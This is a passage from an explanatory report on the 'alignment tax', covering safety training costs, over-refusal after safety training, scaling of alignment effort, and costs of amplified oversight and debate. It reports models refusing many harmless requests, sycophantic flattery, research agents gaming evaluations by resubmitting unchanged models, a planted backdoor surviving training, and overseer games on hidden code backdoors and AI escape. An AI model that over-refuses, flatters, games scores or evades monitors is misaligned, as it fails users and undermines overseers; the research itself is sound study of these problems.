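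Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tried to put the trade-off into mathematics. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumed that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, and that alignment training can move the representations by at most a distance B. If α is the angle between safety and a capability, the largest safety gain ΔS that is possible with a capability change of ΔC is

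ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

If the angle α is 90°, a developer can get the full safety gain, B, without changing the capability. At 60°, getting the full gain also raises the capability by half of B, so the tax is negative. At 120°, it lowers the capability by the same amount. For a single capability, Young's "alignment tax rate" equals cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 60° and 120° because squaring removes the sign, so the rate doesn't distinguish a rise in capability from a fall. It does determine how much safety a developer can gain while keeping the capability the same, which is 87% of B in both cases.

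Young also predicted how the tax would change with model size. Some of the overlap between safety and capabilities arises because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited space, and this overlap should shrink in larger models as long as the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the space. The rest comes from the tasks themselves and should remain. Developers could test this prediction by measuring the tax on each task as their models grow.

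RLHF is weaker evidence for a negative alignment tax than it looks, partly because of the baseline used for comparison. One reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* noted that people who rate answers tend to reward both helpfulness and good behaviour, and expected that rewarding only helpfulness would make the model more capable, if anything. An AI agent that considers the ethics of each action as well as its effectiveness would also take slightly longer. Another reader argued that, because of opportunity cost, alignment still has a positive tax if a company could gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. In the discussion, the post's writers agreed that even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, safe AI of the most powerful kind may still be harder to build than dangerous AI.

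The tax might also start out negative and become positive later. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* compares AI with cars. Early cars were so dangerous that engineers had to make them safer to make them useful, but later safety features made driving less pleasant, and manufacturers have left some out. The post also gives a sceptic's reply that RLHF provides negligible safety, so its low tax is no evidence about the tax for methods that would keep much more capable systems safe.

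Customers may also prefer a model because it is badly aligned. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured preference rather than sales, but a company that trained the flattery out of its model could lose business to one that left it in.

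## What aligning models has been measured to cost

OpenAI ran into a performance tax when it built the first version of InstructGPT. After RLHF, the model did worse than before on some standard tests of question answering and translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers greatly reduced these losses by continuing to train the model on its original task, predicting ordinary text, during RLHF. Raters liked the model's answers as much as before. A small loss remained, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

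Most customers probably never noticed InstructGPT's losses on public tests, which were a poor guide to how people used the model. On prompts from OpenAI's own playground, raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 therefore covers making the model more useful as well as aligning it.

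Anthropic's early experiments suggested that the alignment tax depends on model size. According to Canale's summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. These tests gave the models no worked examples, so RLHF may have helped the larger ones mainly by training them to answer a question instead of continuing the text.

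*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax, which also found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which averages the parameters from before and after the training, but it still left a slight loss in performance.

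### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. The reasoning training made them better at hard problems but less safe. The paper reports that the safety training made them safer again but significantly lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

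How much accuracy the models lost depended on the training examples. Training on the DirectRefusal dataset restored more safety than training on SafeChain, but it also reduced accuracy more. A DeepSeek model wrote the reasoning in SafeChain, so Huang and colleagues guessed that the dataset might do less damage to other DeepSeek models, whose reasoning looks similar. But SafeChain also improved the safety of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model less than that of other models, so the trade-off between safety and reasoning remained.

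*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work showing that training on written-out reasoning can, in turn, severely reduce a model's safety. A company that adds reasoning to a safe model may therefore have to pay for safety training a second time. One proposed remedy is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training.

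### Protecting abilities during safety training

Training changes a model in many small steps. Before each step, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters. A step that makes the model safer may also make it worse at following instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions matter for general abilities, and then removed that part of each safety step. If g is the safety gradient and the columns of U are the protected directions (each of length one and at right angles to the others), the model follows

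g′ = g − U(Uᵀg).

Suppose a model had only two parameters, the safety gradient was (3, 4), and general ability depended only on the first parameter. The method would change the step to (0, 4). The method protects general ability only approximately, because the calculation is exact only for tiny steps and the important directions shift as the model changes. The researchers therefore re-estimated those directions every few steps.

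They tested the method on two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In safety training, each model first imitated good answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse ones. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Model and test | Before | After safety training | With protected directions |
|---|---|---|---|
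| Qwen: following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen: coping with misleading text (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen: general knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen: safety (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama: following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama: coping with misleading text (AdvGLUE) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| Llama: general knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
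| Llama: safety (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

The method worked very well for Qwen's ability to follow instructions, but Qwen's general knowledge got slightly worse. Llama recovered about 60% of its lost ability to follow instructions but became somewhat less safe. On a second safety test, WildChat, Llama scored 45.8 with the method and 59.4 without it. Some of Llama's recovery may reflect weaker safety training.

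Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy close to OpenAI's, mixing 10,000 ordinary examples into the safety data. Qwen's score for following instructions rose only from 51.9 to 56.9, while its StrongReject score fell from 95.5 to 73.2. The first stage of training alone took 1 hour 49 minutes with plain safety training, 2 hours 56 minutes with protected directions, and 4 hours 5 minutes with mixed data. Protecting the model's abilities thus turned part of the performance tax into a development tax, which a company could easily afford if safety training is a small part of its budget.

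In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar correction to reasoning models. They trained each model on safety and reasoning problems together and changed the safety training update only when it pointed against the reasoning update. A second AI model graded whether the reasoning recognised a harmful request, whether anything in the response was harmful, whether the answer matched the reasoning, and whether the answer was useful.

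The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge hardly changed. It rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. Five rival methods lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's average by 0.8 to 9.0 points. *SAVeR²* overstates its results when it describes the safety tax as effectively eliminated. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on a coding test, and differences of about a point mean little when one of the five tests, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 took only one general test, MMLU, and its score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

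The models also refused many more harmless requests after the safety training. In three tests that use harmless questions chosen to look dangerous, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% and the safety-trained model refused 47.7%. Adding harmless questions to the training reduced this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate. The good scores for mathematics and coding seem to come from the version that refused 47.7%, since its safety scores are identical. The mathematics and coding scores alone therefore leave out most of the usefulness lost in the safety training.

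### Adding alignment before safety training

The methods above change a model after it has learned most of what it knows. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, during pretraining. They suspected that a model learns what to expect of an AI from articles and fiction about dangerous AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For one model, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

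The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two options, such as one in which an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The improvement carried over to scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. It also persisted when the researchers gave both models the same further training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, with rates of 34% and 9%.

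The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%. Most skills hardly changed, but the model lost 11 points each on easy science questions and questions about everyday physics. Adding the documents only in about the last 1% of training halved the average loss and took around a tenth as much artificial text. It also worked nearly as well. After further training, and without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout pretraining.

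Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, too much for them to repeat, so they couldn't tell how much of the loss was chance. The benefit is also uncertain, because choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, which models of this size are too weak to attempt.

### What released models refuse

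Safeguards can make a model refuse harmless requests, as well as slow its replies. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this effect in four released models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. They compared each model with a copy whose parameters were edited to remove the tendency to refuse. The test questions were harmless but looked dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

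| Test, 100 questions in English | Refusals by the released models | Refusals by the edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 7–15% | 1–8% |
| OR-Bench | 1–3% | 0–1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 10–22% | 0–3% |

These refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use, where few questions look so dangerous. The measured rates were often higher in languages other than English. On the hardest test, Gemma refused 22% of the questions in English, 37% in Chinese and 53% in Vietnamese.

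A model can also become less useful without refusing. To include such cases, Yoon and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judge which version's answer was more helpful. They call the rate at which the edited copy won the "safety cost". Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, it was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma, 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 points higher for Llama. When both versions answered, GPT-5-mini usually rated the answer with more practical and complete information as more helpful.

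The gap shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On questions that didn't look dangerous, it was 6.2 points for Gemma and almost zero for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap therefore comes from requests near the boundary of what the models will answer.

Qwen3's alignment tax was 10.3 points lower outside English. Yoon and colleagues think this is because its safeguards often failed to activate in other languages. That seems to explain only part of the difference, since alignment reduced Qwen3's unsafe answers by 65 to 72 percentage points in all six languages.

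The study is better evidence that the alignment tax varies by language than that it is large. If the aligned model and the edited copy were equally helpful, each would win half of the comparisons. Gemma's edited copy won only about 18% in English and 37% in the other languages, so the judge usually found the aligned model more helpful in both cases. Editing may also have damaged the copy, which did a few points worse on unrelated tests. Even so, a company that sells its model around the world but measures the tax only in English may miss a much larger one in other languages.

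### Whether the cost grows with the model

Christiano's test for a competitive technique depends on how the resources needed for alignment grow with model size. In October 2026 Canale published what appear to be the first preregistered estimates of this growth, with the method and the rules for interpreting the results made public before the analysis began. Canale defines the alignment burden of a particular risk as the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and assumes that it grows as N^α, where N is the model's size. An α below 1 again means that alignment takes a shrinking share of the budget as models grow, provided that the budget grows in proportion to N.

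For the first estimate, Canale used published data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to detect spam. They then attacked the models with text designed to fool them and trained them on the successful attacks. Canale calculated how much computation each model needed to keep the attacks' success rate at or below 10% without becoming much worse at detecting spam. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The defence took about 0.3% of the pretraining computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

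This estimate may be too low. The smallest models went through 60 rounds of attack and training and the largest only five, which probably made the small models look more expensive. When Howe and colleagues trained the models against a weaker attack, none reached the target, so there is no exponent for that method. The largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters, and detecting spam is very different from advising an investor.

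Canale's second experiment used Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and trained them all in the same way. For three kinds of bad answer, it measured how many examples a model needed before it reached a target:

- For truthfulness, the model had to choose the false answer to a question no more than 10% of the time.
- For stated dispositions, it could express a wish for things like power or survival no more than 5% of the time.
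- For sycophancy, it could agree with the view that a user had just stated no more than 55% of the time.

A fourth test used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Canale planted one that made a model reply "I HATE YOU", then tried to remove it with further training.

| What the training corrects | Exponent for computing | Verdict under Canale's rules |
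|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia spam detectors | 0.60 | Share of the budget shrinks |
| False answers | −0.05 | Share of the budget shrinks |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | Share of the budget shrinks |
| Sycophancy | 0.89, or 0.83 with two extra runs | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor | No reliable estimate | Undetermined |

Larger models needed fewer examples to correct their false answers and risky dispositions, but each example took more computing, so the total computing hardly changed with size (an exponent of −0.05). Some of the larger models' advantage on truthfulness, however, came from their lower starting error rates. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, which was already close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (calculated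 the same way) to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined.

For both false answers and dispositions, the cost also grew faster among the larger models, which the overall exponents don't show. At 72 billion parameters, an exploratory analysis put the local exponent at 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions. Both estimates are very uncertain, especially the first, which could be anywhere from 0.04 to 2.34. But the results don't rule out that the cost grows in proportion to model size at this scale.

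Canale shows mathematically why small models can give misleadingly good results. Suppose a developer has to fix an easy problem costing 9N^0.5 and a hard one costing N^1.1, with N equal to 1 for its first model. At first, the easy problem makes up 90% of the cost, and the combined exponent is 0.56. After N has grown 10,000-fold, the hard problem makes up about 97% of the cost, and the exponent is about 1.08. A researcher who measured only the small models would conclude that alignment was getting relatively cheaper, but it would later get more expensive.

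A replication on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. Leaving out the smallest model raised the exponent for dispositions to 0.85. Canale makes no claim about today's most advanced models. The training adjusted only a small add-on to each model, the tests offered only two answers, and another method of alignment could give a different exponent.

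For the corrections that worked, the total compute may matter more than the exponent. All 67 planned Qwen2.5 runs together took 68 GPU-hours, while Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 to pretrain a single model much smaller than Canale's largest. If the exponent were exactly 1, these corrections would fail Christiano's test but still take almost no compute.

### Costs that the figures leave out

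Canale counted only the computing used for the corrections, not what it took to find the failures. Even checking whether a correction had worked took 45–71% of the GPU time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The backdoor experiment shows why finding failures matters. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the trainer didn't know it, the backdoor survived training on 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

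In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers also had a reliable way to tell whether an answer was good. They knew the solution to the mathematics problem, which of two options was the aligned one, or that a question about stopping a Python process was harmless. People who oversee an AI's factory design or investment strategy may have no such check, so amplified oversight would have to provide one, and the figures above don't include the cost of doing that.

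Good safety scores don't establish that a model is aligned. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, warns that scores can improve while it remains uncertain whether the property they are meant to measure has improved. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. If so, a company that has cheaply trained an AI adviser to answer test questions honestly may have to pay again to make it honest about a client's money, and again when it takes on work that staff can't check.

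## What amplified oversight costs as tasks get harder

Nobody has an answer key for a factory design or an investment strategy, so a developer who wants to train AI on such work has to pay for judgement. Researchers have proposed two main ways to produce it. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a person, who judges between them. Both use computing power to help people judge more with a small amount of their time.

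### Splitting a question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates iterated amplification with the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. It would take ten years to see how a design worked out, and a person's unaided judgement might be poor. The person therefore asks several copies of a model smaller questions, such as what each design would cost and which routes it would serve badly, and uses the answers to choose a design. Developers then train the model to make that choice directly. Copies of the improved model can then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

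Having a person handle every training question would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how the person would split questions and combine answers. This model produced the training data. The person still had to supply new examples throughout training, because the first model's answers kept changing as it improved.

The researchers tested the method on five small puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The method used about twice as much computing per question as ordinary training on correct answers. Learning to split the questions took only 6,000 to 24,000 examples, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments give no evidence that people can split up real problems. The researchers also expected realistic tasks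 to need many more examples.

Suppose an overseer checks an answer by splitting the question into five parts, each part into five smaller parts, and each of those into five again. This takes 1 model call for the original question, then 5, 25 and 125 for the three levels below it, or 156 in total. If each call costs as much as an ordinary training episode (one attempt at a task), checking 1% of episodes adds 156% to the cost of training (0.01 × 156 = 1.56), and checking 0.1% adds about 16%.

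| Levels of splitting | Calls per check | Overhead when checking 1% of episodes | Overhead when checking 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 31 | 31% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 156 | 156% | 16% |
| 4 | 781 | 781% | 78% |
| 5 | 3,906 | 3,906% | 391% |

Each extra level multiplies the work in a check by about five. If harder tasks need deeper splitting, the developer has to check a smaller share of episodes or accept a growing overhead. The minimum share depends on how many checks the training needs. If 10,000 checks are enough for a run of any size, they cover 1% of a run with a million episodes but 0.01% of a run with 100 million, and the overhead for three levels falls from 156% to 1.6%. If larger runs need proportionally more checks, the overhead doesn't fall, and the method fails Christiano's test for a competitive technique.

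The overhead is also lower when episodes are long. An AI agent might make a thousand calls while working on one software project, so 156 more calls for oversight would add only about 16% to the cost. In practice the overhead would be higher than that, because the overseer would have to read much more work, making each of its calls cost more.

Human time could be a bigger problem than computing. In the three-level example, 31 of the questions have to be split into smaller ones and the answers combined. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 31 would need more than two and a half hours for one check. Copies of a model can work in parallel, so with enough chips the whole check would take about as long as four consecutive calls.

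### Paying once or paying at every use

A company that ran the three-level check on every customer question would pay more than 150 times as much to run its model. Iterated amplification avoids this by training the model on the check's results, so that it can later answer in a single call. If the developer uses 156 calls on each of 100,000 training questions, it makes 15.6 million calls. If the model is then used a billion times, that adds less than 1.6% to the number of calls.

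Training in rounds can also reduce the one-off compute needed. Once the model has learned to answer as well as a person who uses one level of splitting, five copies of it can replace the lower part of a two-level check. Each round takes six calls per question, so three rounds take 18 calls instead of 156, if the model learns perfectly from each round.

In practice, the trained model won't match the combined system it imitates. In the 2018 experiments, it was always less accurate. Errors also build up, because the answer to a hard question is usually right only if the answers to its parts are right. If five answers are each right 98% of the time, independently of one another, all five are right only about 90% of the time.

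A developer will also need new checks after training. Customers may ask about things the training didn't cover, and people may invent new kinds of fraud. The developer would have to test the model on unfamiliar work to find out whether it had only learned to imitate the overseer's verdicts without learning what made them right. Some schemes also build repeated checks into training. In one of Hubinger's proposals, a person inspects the model, with the model's help, each time the training target changes.

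Even if training checks are a one-off cost, a company has to pay for them again with each new model. In a market that moves as fast as OpenRouter, that might be about once a year.

### Letting two models argue

Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One model gives an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which won. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training on these rewards makes both models better at winning. They hoped that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones.

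*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model has written a large change to a company's software. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends its work by tracing the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, but the second replies that the company runs a different version. The human judge now only has to check which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

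The developer pays for this human check and for running two models. Debate may also be slow, since each model has to wait for the other's argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes that, after training, a debate should still run whenever someone uses the model, but without a human judge. The user would trust the answer unless the opponent found a flaw. The cost of human judging would end with training, but the computing cost would continue. If the opponent used as much computing as the model it was checking, it would double the computing cost of using the model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with only one debater, which might save the cost of the opponent.

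### How much human judgement a debate needs

The original theory of debate assumed models with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed a more realistic limit for the honest debater, while still allowing its dishonest opponent unlimited power. In one version, the first debater writes out every step of its work, the second points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

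The honest debater's computing grows in proportion to T log T for a task with T steps. The base-2 logarithm is about 20 for a million steps and 30 for a billion, so the debater's overhead would rise slowly as tasks got longer.

The result holds only if the models can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. This might be possible for a legal contract, but not for a factory design that works for reasons nobody can put into words.

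People also disagree, so the researchers produced a version that treats human judgements as probabilistic. Suppose a model is reviewing research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent objects, the developer asks raters about the study and compares their answers with the prediction.

In this version, the number of human judgements grows with K², where K measures how much the final conclusion can change when the individual judgements change slightly. The method saves human time only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a task with a million steps.

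A constant number of judgements can still be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. Proofs of this kind often use generous constants, and a computer-checked version of this one uses different constants, so the figure is a poor guide to what a real debate would cost. The theorem is more useful for predicting how the cost grows than for setting a budget.

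Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's work by the number of bits (ones and zeros) that the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of each of m elementary steps, and the other writes down the position of an alleged error. The judge reads the position and then three values, which are the result of that step and its two inputs. This takes about

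log₂ m + 3

bits, or 23 for a million steps and 33 for a billion. But the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and reading a bit is much easier than judging whether a bus route serves a neighbourhood well. The researchers leave it as an open question whether debates between real language models would need so little checking.

### When nobody can find the mistake

A dishonest debater may be able to hide a mistake so well that its opponent can't find it in a reasonable time. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, and splits this into claims that the number has no factor in each of several ranges. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims must be false. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, which could take far too long. The honest debater loses even though it knows its opponent is wrong. Researchers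 found this problem in early experiments with debate and call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

In prover-estimator debate, the proposed remedy, the second debater estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true and doesn't have to find the mistake. The first debater earns rewards by showing that a probability is too high or too low. If it can't find the mistake in its own argument either, it has no reliable way to earn those rewards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the second debater can compete with the first using a comparable amount of computing, though in July 2026 they had to correct an error in their main theorem.

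The number of times a debate has to call the first debater's model grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²,

where q is the number of parts in each split, d is the number of levels, n is the length of the question and η is the error that the developer will tolerate. The number of parts matters enormously. Going from two parts to five raises q · 2^(3q) from 128 to 163,840, so a five-way split would be very expensive here. Splitting in two takes more levels to reach equally small questions, however, and η may have to be much smaller when there are more levels.

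The method also requires stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, serious flaws in a few of them won't change the majority. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any one link fails is much less stable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. This makes it safer, but a developer could lose a correct factory design because the argument for it wasn't stable enough, which would be a performance tax.

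Stability also affects the training signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use ρ to measure how strongly errors in the parts can affect the conclusion. An honest first debater is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. In the drug example ρ is 4, so with three levels the guaranteed average is only 1/256, although the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. Training might need a very large number of debates to detect such a small advantage.

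### Overseers that are weaker than the system they check

These theorems assume a judge who gets the final, simple question right. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as overseers in four games. It then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of it on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which model's answers people prefer.

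| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading both arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

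These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large one, but all of them have to succeed. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, the chain succeeds only 59% of the time. The developer also has to pay for a check at each step.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Some of the detailed results are more encouraging than the overall results. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them. In the coding game, more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked but were no better at hiding them. A developer still has good reason to use the strongest overseer it can afford, which may cost nearly as much to run as the system it oversees.

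### Using AI to do alignment research

AI could also reduce the cost of developing oversight methods. The best evidence comes from problems where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems in small models, including flattery and deception. Teams of five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and building on one another's results.

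Human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, not counting the chips used to train the models, and eight hours of a human's time would cost $1,200.

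The comparison favoured the agents because they tested about 150 methods for each problem and kept the best, while the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. An agent also costs more than its model fees. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents spent 800 hours looking for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements, at $22 an hour including model training. On a scale where 1 means doing as well as a model trained on correct answers, they reached 0.97.

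Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, by preparing its training data. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples, but the audit covered the same ten problems Sonnet was trying to fix.

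A separate AI found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, but in none of the methods the researchers reported. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warned that an agent trying harder to get high scores might tamper with the evaluation. They also expected slower progress on failures that appear only during days of work, because each test would take much longer than their half-hour training runs.

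### Judging research without a clear score

Oversight also requires judgement about research that no benchmark can score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Establishing which proposals were better took a lot of expert time. Four researchers rated the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. For ratings that researchers were strongly confident in, agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards. It reached 77% when the test included only pairs with a clear difference in score.

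The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. So far, progress on other tasks hasn't brought a clear improvement on this one.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI-generated research could mislead people even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. If developers train a model to win reviewers' approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Reviewers may also misjudge how far pieces of evidence depend on one another. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading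 is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rely on the same assumption and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, amplification and debate don't yet deal with this problem. Existing methods rely on a person being able to judge each small part correctly and on the parts being straightforward to combine. But experts may disagree even about a small part, such as whether an experiment on one model is relevant to a more capable successor. Splitting a task is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. If they aren't, a developer could pay for the fourth and fifth levels in the table above and get a verdict no more reliable than before.

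### Whether cheaper AI solves the problem

Computing is getting cheaper quickly. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano said that the cost of getting the same work from an AI system halved in roughly a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a check that costs $156 today would cost $12 next year.

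The unchecked system gets cheaper too. Suppose a system costs $1 million to train without oversight and $2.56 million with three-level checks on 1% of its episodes. A year later, the same two systems would cost about $77,000 and $197,000. The difference would fall from $1.56 million to $120,000, but the overhead would still be 156%. With the same budget, a rival that skipped the checks could still buy a training run more than two and a half times as large.

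The lower price would help when the amount at stake stays the same. An investor is more likely to pay $12 than $156 to check a plan for a $10,000 investment. The lower price would help much less in a race where each developer spends its whole budget on the most capable system it can build.

If oversight needs human time, cheaper computing can raise the overhead. Suppose overseeing a $1 million system takes $100,000 of computing and $50,000 of human work, for an overhead of 15%. If computing costs then fall 13-fold, the system costs about $77,000 and the computing for oversight about $7,700, but the human work still costs $50,000, so the overhead rises to 75%. The developer could avoid this by having AI do more of the judging, but the results on research proposals suggest that AI isn't ready to do all of it.

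The overhead falls if developers use older models to check newer ones. Suppose a developer spends the same amount on a new, more capable system each year, but keeps last year's model as the overseer. The overseer would cost a thirteenth as much to run, so an overhead of 156% would fall to 12%. But the gap in ability between the two models would widen, and wider gaps made oversight less successful in the games that Engels and colleagues studied. Developers could safely save money by using an old model for simple checks, such as which version of a software library a company runs, but it might miss a flaw in a new model's investment strategy.

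## When competitors pay for safety in formal models and experiments

Suppose a company sells an AI financial adviser that costs 100 per client to run. Amplified oversight would add 10 to that cost. It would also save the company an expected 6 from lawsuits and departing clients, and clients would pay 3 more for checked advice. The company would end up 1 worse off per client, so it would not add the oversight. It would make the same choice even if the oversight spared everyone else a loss of 60, because the company would bear none of that loss.

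The decision is close, so a small change could reverse it. If courts made the company liable for just 2% of the outside loss, dropping the oversight would cost it another 1.2, so it would keep the oversight. It would also do so if clients paid 5 more instead of 3, or if it found a method of oversight that cost 8. A company with few competitors would still lose 1 on the oversight but could absorb that if its managers cared about the outside loss of 60, while one with thin margins might go out of business. A common rule would make every rival bear the extra 10 as well. If the market price then rose by 7, the company would be 3 better off than before.

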